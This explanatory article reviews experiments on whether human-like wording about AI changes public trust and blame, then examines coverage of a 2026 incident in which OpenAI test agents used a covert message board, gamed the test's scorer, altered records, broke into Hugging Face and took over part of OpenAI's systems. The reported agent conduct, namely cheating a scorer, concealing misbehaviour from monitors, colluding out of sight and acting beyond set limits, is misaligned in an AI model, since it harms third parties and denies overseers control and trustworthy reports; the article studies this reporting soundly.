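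Preferences varied between products, which the average does not show. People leaned towards the human-like pitch for recommendation systems and personal assistants. In the first round they leaned towards the plain pitch for drones, but that preference disappeared in a second round that used different human-like wording. Since the researchers tested many pairs and questions separately, a few differences would have appeared by chance. The evidence is strongest for the preference for human-like pitches for personal assistants, which appeared in both rounds when people were choosing for themselves.

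Participants' comments help explain why the wording had so little effect. Many thought about what would happen if the product failed. One chose a self-driving lorry over a passenger vehicle because "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". Others disliked both products and picked the one that could do less damage.

Because of the plain wording, some readers did not realise that the pitches described AI, even though critics often recommend such wording to prevent misunderstanding. The plain pitch described the email assistant Cameron as running on "automatic pattern matching". One participant who chose Cameron said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI", apparently without realising that it was an AI product.

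### Single words

Companies and legislators often speak of "trustworthy AI". Some philosophers object that only a being with goodwill or moral understanding can deserve trust, so machines should be called "reliable" instead. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as “trustworthy” or “reliable”*, gave 478 people a definition of one term or the other, then had them read three short scenarios about AI that helps with planning a journey, parking and steering.

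People who read about "trustworthy" AI and people who read about "reliable" AI gave almost the same answers about the scenarios, including how accountable the AI was for what happened and how confident they would feel using it. On a five-point scale, for example, average confidence in driving with the system was 3.42 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.50 in the "reliable" group. The groups differed on two of eight further questions about driving technology. The "trustworthy" group was more inclined to say that the technology would be easy to learn to use and that such systems "care about our well-being".

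Only the second of those differences is statistically convincing. The result for ease of learning was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and would not be after a correction for the eight questions asked. The result for caring was firmer (*p* = 0.003), but Dorsch and Deroy point out a likely cause. Their definition told people that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so participants may have been repeating what they had just read. Even if the label made the systems seem more caring, it did not make people more willing to use them.

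*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) found that the name given to a decision-making system affects what people think of it. In the first experiment, each of 397 people saw one of ten names, including "algorithm", "computer program", "artificial intelligence", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". They rated how complex, familiar, controllable, human-like and capable the system seemed, and how well it would do 13 tasks compared with a person. In the second experiment, 622 people read about a manager, or a system with one of six names, that assigned a worker's factory jobs or evaluated a worker's call-centre performance. The name changed people's perceptions of the system, such as how complex it seemed, and their judgments of it, including how much they trusted it.

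The result needs careful reading because participants had almost nothing to go on except the system's name, and in the first experiment they had only the name. People who hear "robot" will reasonably picture a different machine from people who hear "statistical model", and different machines deserve different ratings. The name was therefore information about the system as well as a way of describing it. Langer and colleagues caution researchers that findings about people's trust in such systems may differ simply because one team wrote "algorithm" and another wrote "AI". Policymakers face the same difficulty when they compare opinion polls.

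### Machines, tools and companions

The clearest effect comes from Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. In November 2024 they showed 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI either one of three videos about language models or no video. Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data. The videos differed in one section, which presented the models as machines with internal workings, as tools for getting tasks done, or as social companions with intentions of their own.

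The researchers then measured mental-capacity attribution, the degree to which people say a system can think, feel, intend or remember. Participants rated 40 capacities from 1 to 7.

| Kind of capacity | After the companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning or remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, a group that also includes having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
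| Physical, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 together | 2.76 | 2.40 |

People who saw the companion video attributed more thought and feeling to language models, but didn't start to believe that the models had bodies. Their ratings for emotion stayed near the bottom of the scale, so most of them still doubted that chatbots have feelings. The video's effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities that it had mentioned, which suggests that viewers did more than repeat its claims.

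Neither the machine video nor the tool video lowered these ratings compared with seeing no video. Describing AI in mechanical terms may therefore do little to correct people's beliefs, since the viewers seem to have already thought of AI in roughly those terms.

In Chen and colleagues' study, trust in the models' answers averaged 4.31 after the companion video and 4.77 after the tool video, with the other two groups in between. This result does not fit another prediction of the critics' argument, that people who see more of a mind in a system will trust it more. Perhaps people expect a tool to work but think of a companion as someone to talk to.

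Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and ten of the 40 capacities. The companion video had much the same effect. Ratings of the models' cognitive abilities on the repeated items fell from 5.58 to 5.22, although AI systems had improved in the nine months between the experiments. Greater familiarity with chatbots may explain the fall, but the researchers also screened participants somewhat differently the second time.

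This second round also tested what people did. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, with help from an imaginary AI system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong and some contradicted themselves. People gave the same answer as Theta between 74% and 77% of the time whichever video they had seen, and the differences were no larger than chance would produce. The machine video's one useful effect was that people who had seen it agreed with Theta less often when it contradicted itself, 57% of the time compared with 62% across all participants.

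Using Theta also reduced the video's effect. Among people who saw the companion video, those who worked through the questions before rating the models' cognitive ability gave them 5.41, while those who rated them first gave them 5.83. Theta contradicted itself in half of its answers, so using a better system might not have the same effect. Still, the result suggests that seeing what AI does can weaken the influence of what people have been told about it.

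### Chatbots designed to seem human

All these experiments concern descriptions of AI. Other research covers the design of AI systems, such as chatbots with human names, faces or friendly manners. Talking to "David" for twenty minutes is a different experience from reading that a model "thinks", though writers sometimes cite the two kinds of research together. A company can also change a chatbot's design without changing its advertising, while a journalist controls only the description.

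Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, studied chatbot design by having 1,256 people ask a simulated chatbot for investment advice. Each person used one of eight versions, which combined a human photograph or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and a warm or machine-like writing style.

Warm writing and a photograph made the chatbot seem slightly more human, raising its perceived human-likeness by 0.29 and about 0.20 points respectively on a seven-point scale. The name made no difference. Differences between the eight versions explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human people thought the chatbot was, and there were no detectable differences in trust.

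Reani and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-like design lowers people's sense of risk by raising trust. They conclude this because people who saw the chatbot as more human also trusted it more, and those who thought it more competent saw less risk in following its advice. But the experiment randomly assigned the photographs, names and writing styles, not how human the chatbot seemed to each person. Somebody who already likes chatbots may find them both more human and more trustworthy, without either belief causing the other. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis cannot establish causation. The simple correlation between seeing the chatbot as human and seeing its advice as risky was also slightly positive, at 0.10, so the reduction in perceived risk appears only when the analysis separates out the path through trust in the chatbot's competence.

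The researchers' failure to find a direct effect on trust is also inconclusive. The most human version scored 0.57 points higher for human-likeness than the most machine-like one. If the link between human-likeness and trust in the chatbot's competence were wholly causal, that gap would raise such trust by about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, which groups of around 157 people are too small to detect reliably.

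*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 270 American Reddit users. An assistant that displayed three functions instead of one seemed more versatile to them, but not reliably more intelligent, human or trustworthy. People who thought the assistant versatile also tended to think it intelligent, and those who thought it intelligent tended to trust it, so a survey alone would have made the display look far more influential than the experiment found.

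### Why the results differ

The five experiments on descriptions differ in what the researchers changed, how much people read and what they were asked afterwards.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | Amount of material | What people judged | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Verbs, and who does the action | 7 to 8 pages | AI's risks, uses and effects | Little or none |
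| Inie and colleagues | Human-like or plain pitch | Under 80 words per product | Which product to trust | None overall |
| Dorsch and Deroy | "Trustworthy" or "reliable", with a definition | A definition and three scenarios | Driving technology | Two of 13 measures |
| Langer and colleagues | Name of the system | A name, or a name in a short scenario | The system's properties, trust | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | One section of a video | Under 5 minutes | Mental capacities, trust, reliance | Yes, except for overall reliance |

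Differences in content explain much of the pattern. Researchers found the smallest effects where they worked hardest to keep the content the same. The companion video used warmer words than the machine video, but it also presented a different idea of what language models are for and what they are like, which makes it an emphasis frame. Hou and colleagues' warnings went further by giving people new claims to consider.

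The results also depend on what people were asked. Chen and colleagues asked whether language models can think, intend and feel, the beliefs that human-like wording should change first. None of the 13 measures used by Hou and colleagues covered these beliefs. A reader could finish the human-like packet more convinced that a chatbot has intentions without changing their view of AI teachers. In the companion experiment, people's beliefs about the models' minds changed but their overall reliance on the models' answers did not, so a change in one belief need not affect other beliefs or behaviour.

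The longest texts produced almost no effect, while the shortest, just a name, produced one, so the length of a single reading seems to matter less than one might expect. Wording probably matters most when readers have little other information. Seven pages on how a language model works give them many other things to base a judgment on. Most news readers see something between these extremes, often only a headline.

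People also have existing opinions about AI. In the sample studied by Hou and colleagues, 89% had used a chatbot and 74% dealt with AI at least occasionally. Someone who has seen a chatbot succeed and fail has better evidence about AI than a reporter's choice of verb. Such experience would also explain why ratings of Theta's kind of system fell after people had used it. But the warnings changed some opinions about AI in under an hour, so settled views cannot be the whole explanation.

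### What a finding of no effect can rule out

The experiment by Hou and colleagues makes it hard to maintain one version of the critics' claim, that reading a few articles with human-like wording noticeably changes a typical American adult's views on AI's dangers or usefulness. It provides good evidence against a large shift. Inie and colleagues add good evidence that such wording doesn't generally make people trust a product more.

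Neither result is strong evidence about the effects of years of exposure. People in both of Hou and colleagues' groups had already seen human-like descriptions of AI many times before the experiment, so the comparison measures only the effect of one more exposure. To test long-term exposure, researchers would have to change what people read for months, and none of these teams did so. The same limit applies to the positive findings. Chen and colleagues questioned people within minutes of the companion video, and nobody knows whether its effect would have lasted a week.

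A group's average opinion can also stay the same when individual opinions change. Suppose that half of a group takes "the model decides" as a sign of competence and raises its opinion of AI by 0.2 points, while the other half takes it as a sign of danger and lowers its opinion by 0.2 points. The average change is zero, so a test on averages would favour the conclusion that the wording has no effect, although everyone's view has changed. Preferences for products varied in Inie and colleagues' results, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

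Hou and colleagues' participants were also unusually careful readers. They read in a window that hid most of the page and prevented copying, and the analysis included only those who passed a quiz on what they had read. Someone who glances at a headline on a phone and takes "lied" or "wants" at face value would probably have failed the quiz and been excluded. Critics worry most about children, elderly people and others who may easily mistake a machine for a person, but only 7% of the participants were over 60 and none were children.

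## Does wording shift blame from companies to machines?

Human-like wording might change whom people blame for a harm even if it barely changes what they think AI can do. The sentence "the chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice" mentions the chatbot but not the company that built and sold it. Critics suspect that readers of such sentences blame the AI, and that companies benefit. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, suggest that this gives companies a possible incentive to persuade the public that AI models are "agentic", since blame can then fall on an opaque neural network instead of the corporation.

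The critics are right only if naming a doer both raises the blame on that doer and lowers the blame on the company that the sentence leaves out. Experiments support the first effect fairly well, but the second much more weakly.

### Accidents without machines

The best-known experiments on wording and blame did not involve AI. In *How much for a transitive?*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) gave 236 Stanford students a short account of a restaurant fire. In the agentive version, a diner called Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, "the candle toppled and the whole tablecloth ignited". The two accounts used the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. Students who read the agentive version blamed Mrs. Smith more (4.83 against 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also thought she should pay $935 of the restaurant's $1,500 loss, while the others thought she should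 pay $689.

A second experiment tested whether the wording raised the bill only by raising blame. The researchers told 179 students that an independent panel had already scored Mrs. Smith's blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Students who read the agentive version still charged her $731 on average, while the others charged her $578. That $153 gap is not much smaller than the $189 gap between students told the panel's score was 1 and those told it was 4.

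The third experiment used an event that almost everyone knew, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast on live television. Some of the 589 participants read that Timberlake "tore part of the bodice", and others that "part of the bodice tore". They then divided 100% of the blame among Timberlake, Jackson and chance.

| Share of blame | Agentive wording | Non-agentive wording |
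|---|---|---|
| Timberlake | 38.8% | 30.5% |
| Jackson | 27.3% | 26.6% |
| Chance | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The wording had this effect even on people who watched a video of the moment. Agentive wording also raised the average fine that people wanted for Timberlake from about $58,000 to about $89,000, but it did not change the fines for Jackson or for CBS, which broadcast the show.

The extra blame on Timberlake was therefore blame that would otherwise have gone to chance. Agentive wording made an accident look more like somebody's act, but it did not reduce the blame on anyone else. The critics worry that wording about AI shifts blame from a company to a machine, and none of these three experiments tested that.

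The basic effect seems reliable in English. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two fire experiments with a large American sample and found the same results. Croatian students reading in Croatian showed a smaller effect on blame and none on financial liability. The difference could come from the language or the participants, and the size of the effect in Croatian remains uncertain.

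Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether wording causes blame or follows from it. Fausey and Boroditsky examined trial records from London's central criminal court between 1674 and 1913. Courts convicted in 77% of cases whose records contained "burned it" and 57% of those with "it burned". But witnesses may have chosen "burned it" when the accused looked guilty. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* gives some support to that explanation. People who watched an event and then described it were more likely to use agentive verbs if they thought the outcome was intentional. A reporter who writes that an AI system "attacked" a company may likewise have already formed a view of what happened.

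### When the doer is a machine

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, asked the same question about AI. They wrote a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model made by a company called Health A.I., whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". The other version said, in the passive, that a recommendation for the cure was generated by the system. They recruited 157 students and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the main facts. The students rated the responsibility of the company, the AI and the patients from 1 to 100.

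| Average responsibility | AI as doer | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Dr. A.I. | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

On these averages, the wording made almost no difference. Petersen and Almor warn that averages are a poor guide here, because many students gave answers of exactly 0, 50 or 100. They therefore used a statistical model that also accounted for each student's reported experience with AI. They interpret the results as showing that agentive wording led students with little experience to hold Dr. A.I. more responsible, but had no such effect on more experienced students. They also report that it made students, especially the more experienced ones, hold the company less responsible, and they conclude that such wording can stop even experienced people from holding AI companies accountable.

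The finding about Dr. A.I. is modest but believable, whereas the finding about the company is doubtful. The company finding rests on two statistics with opposite signs, one for the wording (*z* = −2.01) and one for how the effect of the wording changes with experience (*z* = 2.42). An effect that lowered the company's responsibility among beginners would therefore shrink as experience grew and eventually reverse, but Petersen and Almor say it gets stronger.

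The corresponding statistics for Dr. A.I. have the same signs (−1.86 and 2.13), and the researchers interpret those as showing that agentive wording raised responsibility ratings among beginners. If they coded both analyses the same way, beginners held the company more responsible after reading the agentive version, and only experienced students held it less responsible. This would also fit the averages, since half of the students rated their experience at 10 or below out of 100.

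The story may also have made it hard for the company to escape blame. Both versions ended with the patients' families preparing a large lawsuit against Health A.I., so every reader learned that the company might have to answer for the harm. Only the agentive version contained the word "error", so the two texts differed in content as well as grammar.

Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found that describing AI as a doer can shift responsibility between people in more than one direction. They drew on Christie's October 2018 sale of *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait produced with a machine-learning program, for $432,500. The auction house publicly described the picture as "not the product of a human mind". All the money went to Obvious, the Paris art collective that had selected and printed the image. Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old who had written code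 that Obvious apparently reused, received nothing.

In the study's main experiment, about 320 people read a story about AI-made art that described the AI as either a tool used by a human artist or an artist itself. The story also had four human roles: the "technologist" created the learning algorithm, the "artist" trained it, the "curator" chose the picture and took it to auction, and the "crowd" made the original works from which the algorithm learned. People who read about an AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and the technologist, and less to the human artist, than people who read about a tool. They also gave less to the artist and more to the technologist when dividing $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans. The pattern was not detectably different when the picture sold well than when it broke copyright law.

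A company that develops an AI system is in roughly the technologist's position, and a business that uses someone else's system is closer to the artist's. If the result carries over from art to accidents, saying "the chatbot lied" would reduce the blame on the restaurant that uses the chatbot and increase the blame on the firm that built it. Critics who fear that AI developers will shift blame to their machines would have to explain why the technologist's responsibility rose. One likely reason is that people who see a system as able to act for itself give more weight to whoever gave it that ability.

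Epstein and colleagues also found in an earlier experiment that people who saw the AI as more human assigned more responsibility to the AI, the technologist and the crowd, without assigning less to the artist. People need not treat responsibility as a fixed amount, so they can assign more to a machine without assigning less to anyone else. The researchers acknowledge that the main experiment's "agent" story both used human-like words and described an AI that acted more independently, so it is unclear whether the words or the described behaviour changed people's judgments.

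Hou and colleagues found that articles describing AI in human-like terms left opinions about AI largely unchanged, and they found no effect on how readers assigned responsibility. Participants ranked the user, developer and AI system by responsibility in six accident stories before reading and six others afterwards. For both technologies combined, the Bayes factors in favour of no effect were between 6.4 and 7.3 for the three parties. Among readers of the articles on language models, the developer's average rank (1 being most responsible) moved from 2.06 to 2.09 after the human-like version and from 1.97 to 2.01 after the plain one.

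This experiment contradicts the others less directly than it seems to. Fausey and Boroditsky changed the sentences that described the accident, while Hou and colleagues changed the articles people read beforehand and had everyone judge identical accident stories. A ranking can also miss changes in blame, because someone who cuts the developer's responsibility from 90% to 60% may still rank the developer first. The result is good evidence that general reading about AI in human-like terms does not change whom people blame for a later accident, but it does not show whether the wording of a report on the accident itself does.

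Together, the experiments make it likely that agentive wording can increase the blame people place on an AI system, at least among those who know little about AI. Blame on the developer appeared to rise in one experiment and stay the same in another, and the result of the third was unclear.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The worry became a practical one in July 2026, when AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was running in supposedly separate environments, used an unauthorised message board to help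 each other cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered what the agents did and why, but excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough. Even a careful account of the findings was therefore bound to focus on the agents, whatever verbs its writers chose.

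Many news stories said that the agents had "gone rogue". In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026), the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli argued that AI companies escape accountability for flaws in their products by describing them in human terms, and that journalists who borrow the wording add to the problem. Others dispute whether plainer words would describe the incident any better.

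California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not hesitate over whom to pursue, which suggests that the wording had not shielded OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. Bonta accuses them of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means interfering with rights that a community shares. He wants court orders to change how OpenAI works, a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had made public.

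Huo (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta's case rests on the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security. This claim counters the excuse critics expect from companies, that a machine acted in a way nobody could have predicted.

News coverage of California's suit against OpenAI used human-like wording for the AI while reporting the accusation against the company. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) carried a summary that blamed the company's lack of safeguards. Boone's Associated Press story, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), said the system had broken into another company "on its own" while reporting the attempt to make OpenAI answer for it. Similarly, most people who read "The dog bit the postman" still expect the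 owner to pay, even though the sentence presents the dog as the one who acted.

Bonta used stronger human-like language than many of the reporters. Boone quotes him as writing that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Bonta treats this conduct as a reason to blame the company, arguing that OpenAI knowingly developed the models without the necessary safeguards. Attorneys general elsewhere reasoned similarly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the model as having allegedly "gained unauthorized access" to computer networks, but blames OpenAI for failing to test and deploy it responsibly.

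OpenAI's reply gives the critics a little support. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He also referred to "misaligned model activity", a phrase that locates the problem in the model. But he then listed what OpenAI had done to understand and fix the problem, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the agents alone were responsible.

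Human-like headlines did not keep OpenAI out of court, but one case cannot settle whether they protect companies, and this one is a weak test. A state cannot sue an AI agent, so Bonta could only sue the company or sue nobody. If wording does shield companies, the effect would appear in suits that officials never file or in smaller penalties, and a suit that went ahead shows neither. Bonta also had a subpoena and OpenAI's admissions, while ordinary readers had only the news. Nobody has shown that the public blamed OpenAI as much as Bonta did.

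The incident was also unusually large and well documented. A single patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice is unlikely to get an attorney general's attention, and the wording of a news story may matter more when nobody investigates further. "Rogue" headlines may even have worked against OpenAI by alarming the public and pressuring officials to act.

The November headlines are a particularly poor guide because they announced a lawsuit against OpenAI and so had to name the company. Stories from July, before any official had accused anyone, would be a better place to look for wording that shields OpenAI from blame. Researchers could give people two accounts of the break-in, one in which the agents attacked Hugging Face and another in which OpenAI ran a test without adequate barriers and its software attacked Hugging Face. Both accounts would have to state the same facts about the barriers,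 and people would have to rate the blame of OpenAI and the agents separately, since a ranking could hide a change.

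## When human-like words inform and when they mislead

The two main reports on what happened at Hugging Face are 38 and 91 pages long, so few people interested in the events were likely to read them. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a popular podcast, spent three days on the reports and published a version in "plain English" on 29 August 2026. His retelling, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), set off a public argument about whether human-like words help people understand what an AI system has done.

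### "Civilizations" of agents

Patel divided the events into three "secret AI civilizations". The first began in May, when agents that OpenAI was training found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. In early July OpenAI repaired the store and deleted the messages without realising what they were. Agents taking a hacking test a few days later set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face. A third group took over part of OpenAI's systems. Patel supposed that agents with impossible tasks felt as if they had spent a week banging their heads against a wall. He wrote that they became "giddy with excitement" on finding one another's messages, and he compared two of their leaders to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

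The next day Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account "dangerously misleading". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted the core of Seth's post in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). Seth argued that agents are software, so they do not feel, assume, want or die, and that they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He thought Patel's wording drew attention away from OpenAI's lax safeguards, misled people about why the agents acted as they did, and encouraged calls for AI rights.

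Seth's complaint about safeguards fits Patel's opening better than the rest of the piece. Patel later calls AI training "kinda sloppy". He cites an estimate by the test's designers that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible, and he says OpenAI seems to have "gotten lazy" with a scorer that checked only for the right secret code. Someone who read only the first lines would have missed OpenAI's mistakes and read instead that civilizations rose and fell while humans remained "in the dark".

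Seth's comparison with water can also mislead people about causes. Nobody at OpenAI programmed the agents to build a message board. According to Patel, OpenAI was training the model to be highly persistent, and agents that could message each other and reach the internet scored higher, so training reinforced both habits. Anyone who pictures water running downhill will miss this history and why it gives reason to expect similar behaviour from the next model trained the same way.

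Jared Kubin, a hedge fund investor whom Marcus quotes, gave an even plainer version, saying that OpenAI had let thousands of programs write to a shared folder and that they wrote text files and folder names there. His description explains how the messages travelled but leaves out what the agents used them for. "People made marks on paper" would likewise be an accurate but useless account of a conspiracy by letter.

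The worry about AI rights depends on whether AI systems can have experiences. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. His post went further, saying flatly that agents "do not experience anything". But many of the words on his list could be accurate even if AI systems have no experiences. "Giddy" implies a feeling, but "discovered" can simply mean that the agents found a channel they had not known about, which they did. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), Masley similarly argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not require felt experience, so a person can say that a model "thinks" without claiming that it has experiences.

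*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026), a survey of the dispute for Nosian Magazine, found that people's employers did not predict their opinions well. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop words such as "suicide" and "self-sacrificing" for agents, while Henry Shevlin, the company's in-house philosopher, warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism". Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company under investigation, called the human-like wording understandable but insisted that the technology is a tool. A researcher at his company who posts as "roon" thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people better for the future. Anthropic's researchers seemed to agree with each other more. The dispute therefore did not simply divide AI companies that promote human-like words from independent experts who resist them.

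### Replacing the words

*We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press by University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and Nanna Inie, argues that human-like descriptions oversell AI systems and hide the limits that make them unlike human minds. Bender and Inie say that even flawlessly performing a task that normally takes intelligence does not make a system intelligent. Inie's experiment on imaginary products found no general effect of human-like wording on trust. The philosopher Adriana Placani argued in 2024 that such wording exaggerates what AI can do and distorts moral judgments, such as whether a system deserves trust or bears responsibility.

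In lecture slides, Bender (2025) quotes another of Edsger Dijkstra's complaints from 1985, that people who talk about machines as if they were human also start talking about humans as if they were machines. He thought advocates of computer-assisted teaching, for example, reduced education to building up conditioned reflexes.

*How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026) is Bender and Inie's guide to doing better, based on a paper they wrote with a colleague, Zukerman, for the journal *First Monday*. Writers should say what a system is for, make people the ones who act, and avoid metaphors of thinking. The guide suggests replacements such as these:

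| Usual wording | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output |
| Goal | Success condition |
| Chatbot | Conversation simulator |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator |

They offer no replacements for words about emotion because they think nothing in AI corresponds to it. They also warn that people can imply emotion without noticing, for example by saying that ChatGPT "struggles" with a task or that a user had to "coax" an answer from it.

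NPR's July headline *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* is a fair test of the method. Saying what the system was for means mentioning the hacking test, and making people the ones who act means putting OpenAI in charge of that test and dropping "gone rogue". The result might be "OpenAI says its test of automated hacking led to a break-in at Hugging Face". This is better in some ways, because readers learn what OpenAI was doing and who the victim was, but they could think that OpenAI's staff carried out the attack. "Rogue" at least made clear that nobody at the company had ordered it. Adding "unplanned" before "break-in" restores that fact without suggesting a rebellion. The new headline still omits that OpenAI blamed its models.

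Making people the subject of the sentence works for "the students used ChatGPT" because students did use it. In the Hugging Face case, people at OpenAI chose to run the test and chose the barriers around it, but no person chose the target. A writer who always makes a person the subject will sometimes have to invent a human decision.

Some of the suggested terms are not neutral either. Bender and Inie like "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" partly because its initials make a "suitably gross acronym". The term is itself an emphasis frame that stresses unreliability and leaves out how often such systems now succeed. A legislator who had seen only that term would have little reason to ask what happens when such a system works well.

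Some critics of human-like words also leave out too much of what happened. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, points out that "rogue" suggests an agent that rebelled or became malicious, and quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who says: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward said this in July, before the detailed reports. According to Patel, the agents were told to break into each target only through the weakness they had been given, so they did not simply do as they were asked. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further than Woodward and says that the agents were not really "cheating" or "hacking" but were poorly restricted and followed a logical path to an outside server. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but they are not a reason to stop calling a break-in a hack.

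### When talk of goals earns its place

The best argument for human-like words is that they help people predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that people can predict a thing's behavior from physics or from its design, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. They can also treat the thing as if it had beliefs and goals, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance. They work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to achieve those goals. People do this automatically when they play against a chess program. On Dennett's view, talk of goals is justified if the predictions come out right, whether or not the program feels anything.

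The software engineer Sean Goedecke applies this to AI in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026). He writes that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a chess program's move better than a remark about multiplying numbers. People also say that Amazon "wants" something without believing that the company has a mind. He thinks that the agents' cooperation, division of labour and occasional refusals at Hugging Face are what one would expect of human-like systems. In his view, people who call models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability, must explain each of these behaviours separately.

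One detail in Patel supports Goedecke better than his own list does. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had found a way to calculate the secret codes that the test asked for. The scorer checked only for the right code, so this was enough to pass. But the agents assumed that a competent tester would also check for cheating, so they worked on altering their records and on swapping the hard target program for an easier one. Someone who knew only the scorer's design would have expected them to hand in their answers and stop. Predicting what they did requires knowing what they were trying to achieve and what they took to be true, including something false. It is hard to say this briefly without words like "assumed", which was on Seth's list.

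But an explanation offered after the event is weaker evidence than a forecast. Goedecke does claim that people who thought of AI as human-like foresaw coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, and that their opponents were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. He concedes that this is partly unfair, since a system can be capable without being human-like. He also says that anyone who expects a parrot trained on human writing to behave like a human has joined his side without knowing it. If so, the two camps sometimes make the same prediction and differ only in the shorthand they prefer.

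Human-like words can also lead to bad predictions. A person who dies for others gives up the rest of their life, so we expect such acts to be rare. An agent whose run is almost over gives up very little. Seth's post, reprinted by Marcus, shows that people on social media were already arguing over whether the agents were "doomed anyway". If they were, an overseer who hears "sacrifice" will expect the behaviour to be rare when it may be common.

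In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, Cheung accepts the weak use of human-like words, which is to predict what a system will do, but rejects the strong use, which treats the system as human in every respect. Someone who treats AI this way may reason that because a human would never go to great lengths for a stupid test, an AI won't either. Here the human comparison makes AI seem less dangerous than it is, whereas critics usually fear that such comparisons make it seem more dangerous.

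Calling a chatbot "just autocomplete" also understates what such systems can do, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked for days without supervision. In Hurley's survey, Shevlin worried that people who think of these systems only as tools will believe them "far more inert, passive, and dumb" than they are. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the technology journalist Casey Newton describes seeing this in readers who told him there was nothing much to worry about because agents have no real intentions. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, once avoided human-like words so as not to excuse the companies. He now argues that the laboratories are responsible for their models but do not fully control them.

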